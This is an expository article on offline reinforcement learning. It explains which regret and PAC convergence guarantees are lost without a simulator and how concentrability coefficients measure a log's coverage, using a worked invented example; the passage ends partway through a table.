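# Offline planning from historical data without a simulator: lost convergence guarantees and remaining coverage assumptions

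## The planning problem and the kinds of guarantee

Offline planning is the task of using a fixed set of past records to choose a rule for making decisions. The planner has no simulator of the process and cannot try actions to see what happens. The task is also called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning studies sequences of decisions, where an early action can change which situations come later and the payoff may arrive only at the end.

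Planners often have only historical records to learn from. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason, which is that people are part of the process in medicine, online education and product recommendation, and it is hard to build an accurate simulator of how they respond. Without a simulator, an algorithm can learn by trial only in the real environment. It makes its worst decisions early, before it has much data, and real patients or customers suffer the consequences. Logging normal operations avoids this because nobody has to change how they decide, but the planner then has to work with whatever data the log happens to contain.

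### Markov decision processes and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

In a small example with invented records, a decision maker first chooses "usual" or "new", then chooses x or y, and finally receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The four possible plans have true success rates, unknown to the planner, of 0.60 for usual-x, 0.50 for usual-y, 0.70 for new-x and 0.30 for new-y. As an MDP, the example has three decision states: the start, "after usual" and "after new". Choosing "new" at the start leads to "after new" with probability 1. Under the Markov condition, x then succeeds with probability 0.70 whatever else is true of the case. If age also mattered, the state would have to include it.

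A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Choose new, then x" and "toss a coin between usual and new, then choose x" are both policies. The value of a policy π, written V^π, is the total reward it earns on average. The first example has value 0.70 and the second 0.65.

Planners also compare single actions, using Q^π(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Suppose π chooses "usual" at the start, x after "usual" and y after "new". Then Q^π(start, new) is 0.30, because π follows "new" with the wrong second step. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity when the best possible choices follow, so Q*(start, new) is 0.70. A planner that relied on Q^π would therefore reject "new", even though it is the better first action under Q*.

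The Bellman equation ties these numbers together from one step to the next. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. For the best policy, a maximum takes the place of the policy's own choice:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. In the example, Q*(start, new) = 0 + max(0.70, 0.30) = 0.70.

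With a fixed number of steps, one pass from the last step back to the first solves the equation. Processes without a fixed end need a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies each expected future value in the equation, so that a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. Value iteration then approaches the solution by starting with any guess for Q* and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 iterations reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

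This strong convergence guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are known. Many authors reserve the word "planning" for that case. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, since a planner that knows the true dynamics only has to compute, while one that doesn't also has to learn. An offline planner can still estimate a model from the records and run value iteration on it. The sweeps converge just as fast, but to the best policy for the estimated model. How good that policy is in the real environment is a statistical question that depends on how the data were generated.

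### Three kinds of access

Chen and colleagues sort the theory by how the learner obtains data, and distinguish a simulator, online episodes and a fixed dataset.

A simulator, or generative model, accepts any state and action and returns an independent draw of what happens next. A planner who doubts new-y could estimate its success rate from 500 draws, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the simulated failures would harm nobody. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for the traditional position of researchers in the field, who own the process that generates the data and so are limited more by computing time than by evidence.

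Online access is more restrictive. The learner acts in a series of episodes. Before episode k, it uses the previous k − 1 episodes to pick a policy π_k, then runs that policy from start to finish and adds the result to its data. It cannot jump to a state of its choice, so to find out what x does after "new", it must first choose "new". Experiments can also reduce performance, since each trial of new-y has an expected success 0.40 lower than new-x. Still, the learner can correct its mistakes, because if it overestimates a plan, it tries the plan, sees it fail, and revises its estimate.

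This correction is unavailable with a fixed dataset. Someone else chose the actions, using a logging policy that may be unknown, and the analyst in Rawat's description gets a fixed log and cannot change the assignments that produced it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the same difference in terms of coverage, the degree to which the data contain the situations a policy would meet. An online learner creates coverage by exploring, whereas an offline learner has only the coverage already in its dataset. Most of the theory also treats the log as a set of independent single steps, although real records usually come as whole episodes whose steps depend on one another.

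In the example, the log holds 1,000 invented episodes.

| Plan | Episodes | Successes | Observed rate | True rate (unknown to the planner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 900 | 549 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| usual-y | 50 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| new-x | 45 | 32 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| new-y | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

### Regret, PAC guarantees and the optimality gap

Every guarantee in this field builds on one quantity. The optimality gap of a policy is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in question:

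gap(π) = V* − V^π,

with both values averaged over the starting states the policy will face. New-x has a gap of 0, usual-x 0.10, usual-y 0.20 and new-y 0.40. Other names for it are suboptimality and simple regret. The guarantees differ in what they do with the gap.

Cumulative regret adds up the gaps of all the policies that a learner runs:

Regret(K) = gap(π_1) + gap(π_2) + … + gap(π_K).

Suppose an online learner tries each of the four plans 25 times. Its regret is then 25 × (0.10 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.40) = 17.5. If it then settles on new-x, its regret stops growing. A learner that never leaves usual-x adds only 0.10 per episode, but after 1,000 episodes its regret is 100. Cumulative regret therefore includes the losses from experimenting and from failing to experiment. The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average gap per episode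 goes to zero.

Bayesian regret is cumulative regret averaged over a prior, a probability distribution that represents the learner's initial beliefs about the environment. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, use this measure for a learner that acts over many episodes and updates its beliefs before each one. They note that bounds for the worst-case environment are more common in the literature. If a prior gives equal weight to two environments, and a learner has regret 20 in one and 60 in the other, its Bayesian regret is 40, which does not show which environment has the higher regret. Because regret is never negative, regret in an environment with prior probability one half cannot exceed twice the average. For an environment with very low prior probability, the corresponding limit is too loose to be useful.

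PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the term has two versions. In Steier's version, a learner runs for a stated number of episodes and then outputs a policy whose gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) instead counts the episodes in which the learner's gap exceeds ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, that count stays below a stated bound, however long the learner runs.

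Chen and colleagues describe how to turn a regret bound into a PAC guarantee on the output policy. If we run the learner for K episodes and pick one of its K policies at random, the expected gap of that policy is the expected regret divided by K. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, then bounds the probability of a large gap. For example, if the expected regret over 1,000 episodes is 17.5, the expected gap is 0.0175, and the gap exceeds 0.175 with probability at most 0.10.

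The counting version does not follow from a regret bound in this way. Dann and colleagues prove that, for small ε, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear expected regret and a finite number of bad episodes on every problem with two actions and success-or-failure rewards. Sublinear regret on all such problems requires trying each action infinitely often, including the worse one, which makes the number of bad episodes infinite. An algorithm with an excellent regret bound could therefore still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment, though less and less often. A paper on medical decisions may use "PAC" for either version, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

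An offline planner receives the log, computes one policy and hands it over. Nothing is revised between episodes, so there is no sequence π_1, π_2, … whose regret can be added up. The log's 1,000 episodes have a cumulative regret of 900 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.40 = 102, but that total comes from the original decisions, and the planner can't change it. Picking one of the logged policies at random, as in the conversion from regret to PAC, returns the logging policy, with a gap of about 0.10.

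One could instead measure regret after deployment by summing the policy's suboptimality gap over episodes. If the policy stays fixed for K episodes, the sum is K times the gap, so it adds no information beyond the gap itself. The sum grows linearly with K unless the gap is zero, so no fixed suboptimal policy has sublinear regret.

The PAC guarantee is a closer fit. Its output version bounds the gap of one policy, and Chen and colleagues state the offline goal the same way, as a gap of at most ε with high probability. However, the number of samples does not carry over. Online, a bound such as "after N episodes" assumes that the learner decided what to do in those episodes. Offline, N counts records that someone else chose, and a million of them may all show usual-x. A bound on the gap then needs a further assumption about what the records cover, which no sample size can replace. So only the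 optimality gap applies directly to a policy computed once from fixed data.

Papers use the word "regret" for different quantities. Fellows and colleagues use "true regret" for the gap of a single deployed policy. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, use "Bayesian regret" for a quantity with no sum over episodes. (A bandit is a decision problem with one step and no change of state.) They hold the dataset fixed, treat the true rewards as uncertain given the data, and look for the smallest ε such that the gap of the chosen policy is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A bound on Bayesian regret from the online literature is no evidence about that quantity, despite the shared name.

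Researchers agree on the gap as the target but treat chance differently. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, fix the true environment and average the gap over all the datasets that the logging process might have produced. Chen and colleagues also fix the environment, but they require a small gap on most datasets. Petrik and colleagues fix the dataset and consider many possible environments. The first two approaches describe how a method performs over many logs. The third fits the situation of someone who has one log and must act on it, but it needs a prior that this person is willing to defend.

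### Choosing the highest observed average

The obvious way to use the log is to treat the observed success rates as the true ones. The planner then works backwards. After "usual", it chooses x (0.61) over y (0.48), and after "new", it chooses y (0.80) over x (0.71). At the start, it chooses "new" (0.80) over "usual" (0.61), so its plan is new-y.

The true success rate of new-y is 0.30, not the 0.80 the planner estimated. That is 0.40 below the best plan, new-x, and 0.30 below usual-x, the plan followed in nine out of ten logged episodes. Planning from the log therefore gave a worse result than keeping the usual plan. The Bellman recursion found the exact optimum of the estimated model, but the estimate for new-y rested on only five episodes.

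A plan with a true success rate of 0.30 has about a 3% chance of succeeding four or more times in five trials. The example log has only one rarely tried plan. With twenty such plans, each tried five times, the chance that at least one shows four or more successes is about 47%. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate picks out whichever estimate chance has inflated most, and estimates based on few records are the easiest to inflate. Real problems with several steps can have thousands of rarely tried plans.

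Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the fault can occur at any sample size of 500 or more. For each such size, there is a bandit problem in which the best action accounts for over 90% of the data on average, yet choosing the action with the highest observed average reward has an expected gap of almost 0.3, on rewards between 0 and 1. The problem may differ between sample sizes, so the misleading actions can stay rare as the log grows.

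Chen and colleagues give a simple example with a good action of mean reward 1 and a bad action of mean reward 0, both with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The log contains N − 1 samples of the good action and one of the bad action. With probability 0.5, the good action's average falls below 1, and with probability at least 0.15, the bad action's single sample exceeds 1. Both happen with probability at least 0.075, in which case the rule picks the bad action and loses 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2.

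More data would help if it included more episodes of new-y. If the same logging policy had run for 100,000 episodes, about 500 of them would include new-y, and its observed success rate would almost certainly be close to 0.30. But a planner with a fixed log cannot collect those episodes. If the extra 99,000 episodes were all usual-x, new-y would still have four successes in five, and the rule would still choose it.

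## What posterior sampling and UCB guarantee, and which proof steps need new data

Four successes in five episodes were enough to make the planner choose new-y. Flukes like this are common in online learning, yet many online learners have been proved to have regret that grows only like the square root of the number of episodes. Most of these proofs concern posterior sampling or upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms. The proofs share three steps, and only the last one needs new data.

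### The two algorithms

Posterior sampling starts from a prior over MDPs. Before each episode, the learner updates the prior with all its data, draws one MDP at random from the resulting posterior, and computes the best policy for that MDP. It follows this policy for the whole episode and adds the results to its data. The learner therefore chooses each policy with the probability, given the data, that it is the best. W. R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, and Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband and colleagues named the method PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning).

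A UCB learner instead chooses its model from a confidence set, which contains every MDP that fits the data at a chosen level of confidence. It looks for the MDP in the set and the policy that together give the highest value. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) shows the two algorithms side by side, and the only real difference is how they choose the model. Searching the set can take a lot of computation, so many UCB learners add a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions that have fewer records.

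Both methods are easy to apply to the log of 1,000 episodes, because only the four success rates are uncertain. With a uniform prior on each rate, the posterior is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the successes plus one and the failures plus one. For UCB, the upper limit in the table below is the observed rate plus √(ln 40 / 2n), capped at 1, where n is the number of episodes used to estimate that rate. This is a 97.5% upper limit for a single rate by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its mean.

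| Plan | Episodes | Posterior | Posterior mean | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 900 | Beta(550, 352) | 0.610 | 0.66 |
| usual-y | 50 | Beta(25, 27) | 0.481 | 0.67 |
| new-x | 45 | Beta(33, 14) | 0.702 | 0.91 |
| new-y | 5 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.714 | 1.00 |

UCB picks new-y. PSRL picks it in about 56% of draws and usually picks new-x in the rest.

Online, this would be reasonable. Twenty real trials of new-y would produce about six successes, since its true rate is 0.30. The posterior would become Beta(11, 16), with a mean of 0.407, and the upper confidence bound would fall to 0.67. UCB would then switch to new-x, and PSRL would choose new-y in fewer than 1% of draws. The twenty trials would add 20 × 0.40 = 8 to the regret. Offline, nobody runs the trials, so the posterior for new-y stays at Beta(5, 2).

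### How fast regret grows

The bounds depend on the number of states S, actions A, steps per episode H and episodes K. The total number of steps is T = HK, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The symbol Õ means "of this order, ignoring logarithmic factors".

In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved that PSRL has Bayesian regret Õ(HS√(AT)) under any prior, where H is the paper's τ. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on the average gap per episode.

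The bound describes how regret grows, and its values can be too large to be useful. With the constants in the paper's appendix, the bound for 1,000 episodes of the running example is about 6,370, although regret there cannot exceed 1,000. Simulated regret is much lower. One of the paper's tests is RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the learner earns the large reward only by swimming repeatedly against the current. Over 10,000 steps, PSRL had a regret of about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, a UCB learner.

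In work that first appeared in 2016, Osband and Van Roy improved the bound by a factor of √S, to Õ(H√(SAT)). Their theorem assumes independent Dirichlet priors on the transition probabilities. (A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two outcomes.) Proofs of the √S improvement have had problems.

The difficulty comes from estimated transition probabilities, which weight the next states' values in the Bellman equation. The learner computes those values from the same estimated model, so they may be high where the probabilities are too high, and then the errors add up. If the values were fixed in advance, overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel, however many states there were.

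Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, ran into this problem when they announced a worst-case bound of Õ(D√(SAT)) for a more optimistic version of posterior sampling in tasks without episodes. The diameter D is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route. Their proof used a lemma that bounded the total error of the estimated probabilities independently of S. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, showed that this error grows like √S. For example, with 100 equally likely next states and 10,000 observations, the absolute errors add up to about 0.079 on average, while the lemma implies a total below 0.024 with 95% probability.

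*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) had already reported the mistake. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022) write in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* that Agrawal and Jia acknowledged it. The journal version of Agrawal and Jia's paper, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a corrected bound of Õ(DS√(AT)), which removes the claimed improvement.

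Osband and Van Roy's bound is also in dispute. Gast, Gaujal and Khun wrote in *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits* (2021) that they believe the proof of its central lemma is incorrect. This matters less now, because Goo and Hong proved the same rate with a different argument in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their proof covers unmodified PSRL under any prior, including those in which rewards and transitions are correlated. They compare both the sampled and the true transition probabilities with the observed frequencies, which confines the extra √S to a term that matters only when K is small.

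*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a UCB learner can achieve worst-case regret of order min{√(SAH³K), HK}, again ignoring logarithms, when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. No algorithm can improve on this order for any K. The corresponding PAC guarantee needs about SAH³/ε² episodes. For the example's three states, two actions and two steps, with ε = 0.05, that is 19,200 episodes before constants and logarithms.

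The table below converts the episodic bounds to the same units.

| Source | Learner | Regret | Bound, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | PSRL, any prior | Bayesian | S√(AH³K) |
| Osband and Van Roy | PSRL, independent Dirichlet priors | Bayesian | √(SAH³K), original proof disputed |
| Agrawal and Jia | Optimistic posterior sampling, no episodes | Worst case | DS√(AT), corrected |
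| Tiapkin and colleagues | Optimistic posterior sampling | Worst case | √(SAH³K) for large K |
| Zhang and colleagues | UCB | Worst case | min{√(SAH³K), HK} |
| Goo and Hong | PSRL, any prior | Bayesian | √(SAH³K) for large K |

Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, report that unmodified PSRL still has no worst-case regret bound. The worst-case results for posterior sampling are all for versions with added optimism. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that PSRL can satisfy a Bayesian bound and still learn slowly in particular environments.

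### Comparing a policy with its own prediction

The gap in episode k is hard to bound directly because the learner doesn't know the best policy and may never have tried it. The proofs therefore introduce the value the learner predicted for π_k, the policy it ran.

Write M* for the true MDP, M_k for the model the learner used, and V(π, M) for the value of policy π in model M. Adding and subtracting the prediction V(π_k, M_k) gives

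gap(π_k) = [V(π*, M*) − V(π_k, M_k)] + [V(π_k, M_k) − V(π_k, M*)],

where π* is the best policy for M*.

The first bracket compares the true optimum with the prediction. In PSRL, if the prior correctly describes how the true MDP arose, the true MDP and the sampled MDP M_k have the same distribution given the data, so their optimal values have the same average. The prediction equals M_k's optimal value because π_k is the best policy for M_k, so the first bracket averages zero. In UCB, the confidence set contains the true MDP with high probability, and the learner picks the highest value in the set. When the set contains the true MDP, the prediction is at least as high as the true optimum, so the first bracket is zero or negative.

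Either way, only the second bracket can add to the bound. It is the policy's predicted value minus its true value, so it does not involve the unknown best policy. In the example, UCB predicts 1.00 for new-y, which has a true value of 0.30, so the second bracket is 0.70, above the gap of 0.40.

This argument does not depend on who chose the actions in the data, so it also works for a fixed log. In the example, the upper confidence bounds lie above all four true success rates. For PSRL, the sampled and true models still have the same distribution given the log, as long as the prior is right and the people who chose the logged actions did not rely on relevant facts missing from the records.

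The remaining guarantee is about an average over possible environments. Given the log and the uniform priors, the highest of the four rates has an expected value of about 0.779 and new-y has an expected value of 0.714, so a planner who accepts those priors calculates an expected gap of about 0.065 for new-y. The true gap is 0.40. The calculation is still correct, because it averages over every environment the prior allows, weighted by how well each one fits the log. In most of these environments, by weight, new-y does much better than in the one where the planner has to act.

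### Bounding the prediction error by the model error

The next step traces the prediction error back to errors in the model. With the Bellman equation, subtracting the true value from the predicted one at any step leaves the model's error at that step, plus the average difference in value from the next state onwards. Repeating the subtraction until the end of the episode gives

V(π, M_k) − V(π, M*) = expected sum of the model's one-step errors,

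where the expectation follows π in the true MDP.

Each one-step error has a reward part and a transition part. If the model predicts a reward of 0.8 and the true average is 0.5, the reward part is 0.3. If the model assigns 10 percentage points too much probability to a state worth 1 and 10 too little to a state worth 0, the transition part is 0.10.

Suppose PSRL draws a success rate of 0.75 for new-y. Choosing "new" always leads to "after new", which the model predicts correctly, so the first step adds no error. The whole prediction error, 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, comes from the second step, where the policy chooses y. Errors about usual-x or usual-y don't matter because this policy never chooses "usual".

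With N records of a state-action pair, the model's error there is typically of order 1/√N, so a hundred times as many records reduce it by a factor of ten. Osband and colleagues use a confidence set whose width for each pair is √(14S log(2SAKt)/N), where t is the time at which the episode starts. The example's bonus, √(ln 40 / 2n), has the same form.

This step also works offline. The equation is algebra and holds for any policy and any two models. If the records are independent, the error is still of order 1/√N, where N is now the number of logged records. The limits are about 0.05 for usual-x, 0.20 for new-x and 0.61 for new-y. All three are valid, but a limit of 0.61 on a success rate is too loose to be of much use. With N = 0, the records give no limit.

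### Adding up the errors

Online, each time a policy visits a state-action pair, it adds a record of that pair. The error on the k-th visit is therefore roughly 1/√k, and the errors over n visits add up to at most

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n,

because the sum is smaller than the area under 1/√x from 0 to n. Over 10,000 episodes, the total is at most 200, an average of 0.02 per episode.

A full MDP has SA state-action pairs, which share T visits. Each visit adds 1/√n to the total, where n is the pair's visit count so far. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and is at most 2√(SAT). Multiplying this by H, the largest value a next state can have, and by the √S in the width of the confidence set gives the 2013 bound of HS√(AT). Osband and colleagues also account for the learner updating its counts only between episodes. Each pair is visited fewer than 2H times while its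 recorded count is H or less, so this delay adds only a term that does not grow with T.

Offline, the counts never change. A planner that deploys new-y relies on the same five records in all 10,000 episodes, so the errors add up to 10,000/√5, or about 4,472, instead of 200. Each episode adds the same 0.447, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes and cannot show that regret is sublinear.

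This third step quantifies how online learners correct their mistakes using the data that each high-regret episode adds. An offline planner finishes before those episodes happen, so it can't use their data to correct its plan.

An organisation could deploy new-y, record the outcomes and refit the model. It would then be learning online, in large batches, with the usual drawbacks of trial and error.

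More computation cannot replace those records. Ten thousand draws from Beta(5, 2) describe that distribution accurately but add no evidence about new-y. Reusing the records makes the estimate worse. If the planner updates on the same log five times, the posterior for new-y becomes Beta(21, 6). Its mean rises to 0.778 and its standard deviation halves, so it is more concentrated around a wrong value.

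A recent variant of PSRL by Boone and colleagues separates the decision to explore from the exploration itself. The learner computes the best policy for the observed frequencies and the best policy for one posterior draw. If the second policy is worse than the first under the observed frequencies, the learner spends the episode on a fixed exploration policy. Otherwise it runs the first policy. If the exploration policy can reach every state-action pair and the MDP has a single best policy, regret on that MDP eventually grows only like log K.

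An offline planner can run the same test. On the example log, new-y is best under the observed frequencies, but something else is best in about 44% of posterior draws. This is a useful warning that the log does not settle the choice. An online learner would respond by exploring, but the offline planner can't, so the figure stays at 44%.

### Why no offline method can work for every MDP

The failure of these proofs offline doesn't by itself rule out a different method with a different proof, but a simple argument does. A method must choose once between two actions, a and b, using a log that contains n records of a and none of b. Action a always gives a reward of 1/2. Action b always gives 0 in one possible environment and 1 in the other.

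Both environments produce exactly the same log. Any planning rule must therefore choose b with the same probability p in both.

- If b pays 0, the best action is a, and the expected gap is p/2.
- If b pays 1, the best action is b, and the expected gap is (1 − p)/2.

The two gaps add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, regardless of the number of records.

The same example rules out a general PAC guarantee. Every policy the planner could return, including one that mixes a and b, has a gap of at least 1/4 in one of the two environments. For any ε below 1/4, the probabilities of a gap above ε in the two environments therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. This means no offline rule can guarantee a gap of at most ε with probability above 1/2 in every MDP. Nor can any rule be the best on every instance, since "always a" is optimal in one environment and "always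 b" in the other.

An online learner would try b once, lose at most 1/2 and know the answer.

Adding a prior doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the prior gives the two environments equal probability, both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The best action would earn 3/4 on average, so the expected gap is again 1/4. If the prior instead gives a 90% probability that b pays 1, the planner chooses b, and the expected gap falls to 0.05. That improvement comes entirely from the prior, and the log contains no evidence about whether 90% was justified.

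A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about coverage. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that state-action pair. For the policy "always b", the coefficient is infinite. Steier states more generally that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions.

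In the example, if we assume that the log covers the best policy, we rule out the environment where b has reward 1. The planner can then safely choose a. But the log is the same in both environments, so the planner cannot use it to check the assumption.

Sample size matters once coverage is positive. Suppose the logging policy takes b 1% of the time. A log of 100 records contains no b with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the expected gap in one of the environments is still at least 0.37/4, or about 0.09. With 1,000 records, the chance of seeing no b falls to about 0.00004. Longer processes need far more data, since a policy that chooses by coin toss produces a given sequence of 20 two-way choices only about once in a million episodes.

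### Three meanings of convergence

A claim that an offline planning method converges could be about the computation, the posterior or the policy, so it helps to ask which one converges and to what.

A computation converges when more computing time brings it closer to the exact answer for the model it was given. For example, value iteration on the example log settles on new-y. Bayes-adaptive tree search, which plans over future changes in the posterior, likewise converges only to the best plan for the posterior it starts from. The regret theorems assume this kind of convergence, and Goo and Hong explicitly assume exact posterior draws and exact planning.

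A posterior converges if it concentrates on the true values as records accumulate. After 100,000 episodes under the example's logging policy, the posterior for new-y would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, down from 0.16 after five records. For an action that never appears in the log, the posterior changes only if the prior links that action to others. In the two-environment example, a planner that starts with a 50% probability that b gives a reward of 1 always stays at 50%. A prior that gives the truth zero probability also prevents convergence.

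A policy converges to the true optimum when its gap goes to zero. Neither the computation nor the posterior for the logged actions ensures this. In the two-environment example, the computation is trivial and the posterior gives the exact reward of action a, but the gap may still be 1/2.

The policy can also be right while parts of the posterior remain wide. If new-y had succeeded in two of its five logged episodes, the planner would have chosen new-x, the best plan, even though the posterior for new-y would still have been wide. The online theory relies on the same fact. Goo and Hong do not assume that the posterior converges to the truth, because a learner can stop trying a plan once it is very unlikely to be the best.

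A convergence plot from planning software usually concerns only the computation, and gives no information about the policy's gap.

### What carries over to a fixed log

| Guarantee | On a fixed log | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration converges to the best policy for the estimated model | Kept | It needs only the model and computing time |
| A policy's prediction error equals the expected sum of model errors along its own visits | Kept | The equation holds for any two models |
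| The sampled and true models have the same distribution given the data | Kept under an assumption | The prior is right, and the records omit nothing relevant that guided the logged actions |
| The optimistic value is at least the true optimum, with high probability | Kept under an assumption | The records come from the process that the policy will face |
| The posterior concentrates on the truth | Kept under an assumption | The log keeps growing for the state-action pairs in question, and the prior does not exclude the truth |
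| The returned policy has a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ | Kept under an assumption | The log covers a good policy and has enough records, and the method allows for poorly covered actions |
| Model errors add up to order √T | Lost | Running the policy adds no records |
| Regret is sublinear | Lost | A fixed policy with a positive gap loses the same amount in every episode |
| Regret on each MDP grows like log K | Lost | The learner needs episodes in which to explore |
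| A PAC guarantee holds for every MDP | Lost | Two environments with different best actions can produce the same log |

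## Measuring how well the records cover a policy

In the two-environment example, the log held many records of one action and none of the other. Coverage in most logs falls between these extremes, and the concentrability coefficient C measures how much sparse records weaken an estimate. Jiang and Xie give a short derivation of C for estimating the value of one given policy.

### From errors on the data to the error in a policy's value

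Suppose the planner has a function f that estimates Q^π, the value of each action when π is followed afterwards. Averaging f over the starting states, with π choosing the first action, gives an estimate V_f of the policy's value. The Bellman error of f at a state-action pair is the amount by which f breaks the Bellman equation there:

e(s, a) = f(s, a) − [ r(s, a) + γ · E f(s′, a′) ],

where π picks a′ in the next state s′. If f equals Q^π, the error is zero everywhere.

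Now follow π through an episode with states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The initial estimate can be written as

f(s₀, a₀) = [f(s₀, a₀) − γf(s₁, a₁)] + γ[f(s₁, a₁) − γf(s₂, a₂)] + …,

because every later term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The discounted rewards r₀ + γr₁ + … average to V^π. Subtracting them and taking averages turns each bracket into a Bellman error:

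V_f − V^π = E[ e(s₀, a₀) + γe(s₁, a₁) + γ²e(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The occupancy d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that π spends at each pair, (1 − γ) times the sum over t of γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a). The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The equation then becomes

V_f − V^π = 1/(1 − γ) · E_{d^π}[e].

The error in the policy's value exactly equals the average Bellman error under the policy's own occupancy, divided by 1 − γ.

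The planner cannot measure that average, since the records follow a different distribution, d^D. To move from one to the other, first replace the average error with the root mean square error, which is at least as large. Then multiply and divide by d^D:

E_{d^π}[e²] = Σ (d^π/d^D) · d^D · e² ≤ C · E_{d^D}[e²], with C = max d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a).

Here 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinite. Using data collected by a different policy multiplies the error bound by √C.

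The last step bounds the error on the data. Suppose the planner picks f from a finite class F by minimising an estimate of the squared Bellman error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root mean square error on n independent records is then of order V_max · √(log(|F|/δ)/n), where V_max is the largest possible total reward. This step assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that one exact step of dynamic programming never leads out of the class. Altogether,

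|V_f − V^π| ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C · log(|F|/δ) / n ),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor.

The example log illustrates the √C factor. The observed rates are wrong by 0.01 for usual-x and new-x, 0.02 for usual-y and 0.50 for new-y. Weighted by how often each plan appears in the log, the root mean square error is only 0.037, so the estimates look very accurate on the data. But new-y makes up only 0.5% of the log, so C = 200 and the bound on its error is √200 × 0.037, or about 0.52. This is nearly tight, since the actual error is 0.50. For new-x, the bound is much looser, at 0.17 compared with an actual error of 0.01.

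The bound grows quickly in longer problems. Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, so that V_max = 10, with 1,000 candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and C = 20. With 100,000 records, the bound is about 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, ignoring constants. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 7.9 million records, or about 400,000 if C = 1.

C is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1, so neither can be smaller than the other everywhere. It equals 1 when the data match the policy's visits exactly.

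A policy can also have a small C even when no logged episode followed it. Suppose half the episodes begin with a and half with b, and both actions lead to the same state. Episodes that begin with a continue with c, and those that begin with b continue with d. The plan "a, then d" never occurs in the log, but each of its two steps accounts for half the records at that step, so C is 2. Under the Markov condition, records of d after b are just as informative about d after a. Methods that weight whole episodes cannot use those records to evaluate the plan, because they need episodes that took the entire sequence.

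### What coverage costs on the example log

For processes with a fixed number of steps, *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) compares the two distributions at each step and takes the largest ratio as C. At the first step, the plan new-x always chooses "new", which appears in 5% of the log, so the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. At the second step, it always takes x after "new", which appears in 4.5% of the log, so the ratio is 1/0.045 = 22.2. C is therefore 22.2.

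The table also gives the margin of error for each observed rate. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, with the 5% risk split equally among the four plans, so they hold for all four together with 95% confidence.

| Plan | Share of log | C | Margin with 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 90% | 1.1 | ±0.053 | 1,130 |
| usual-y | 5% | 20 | ±0.225 | 20,300 |
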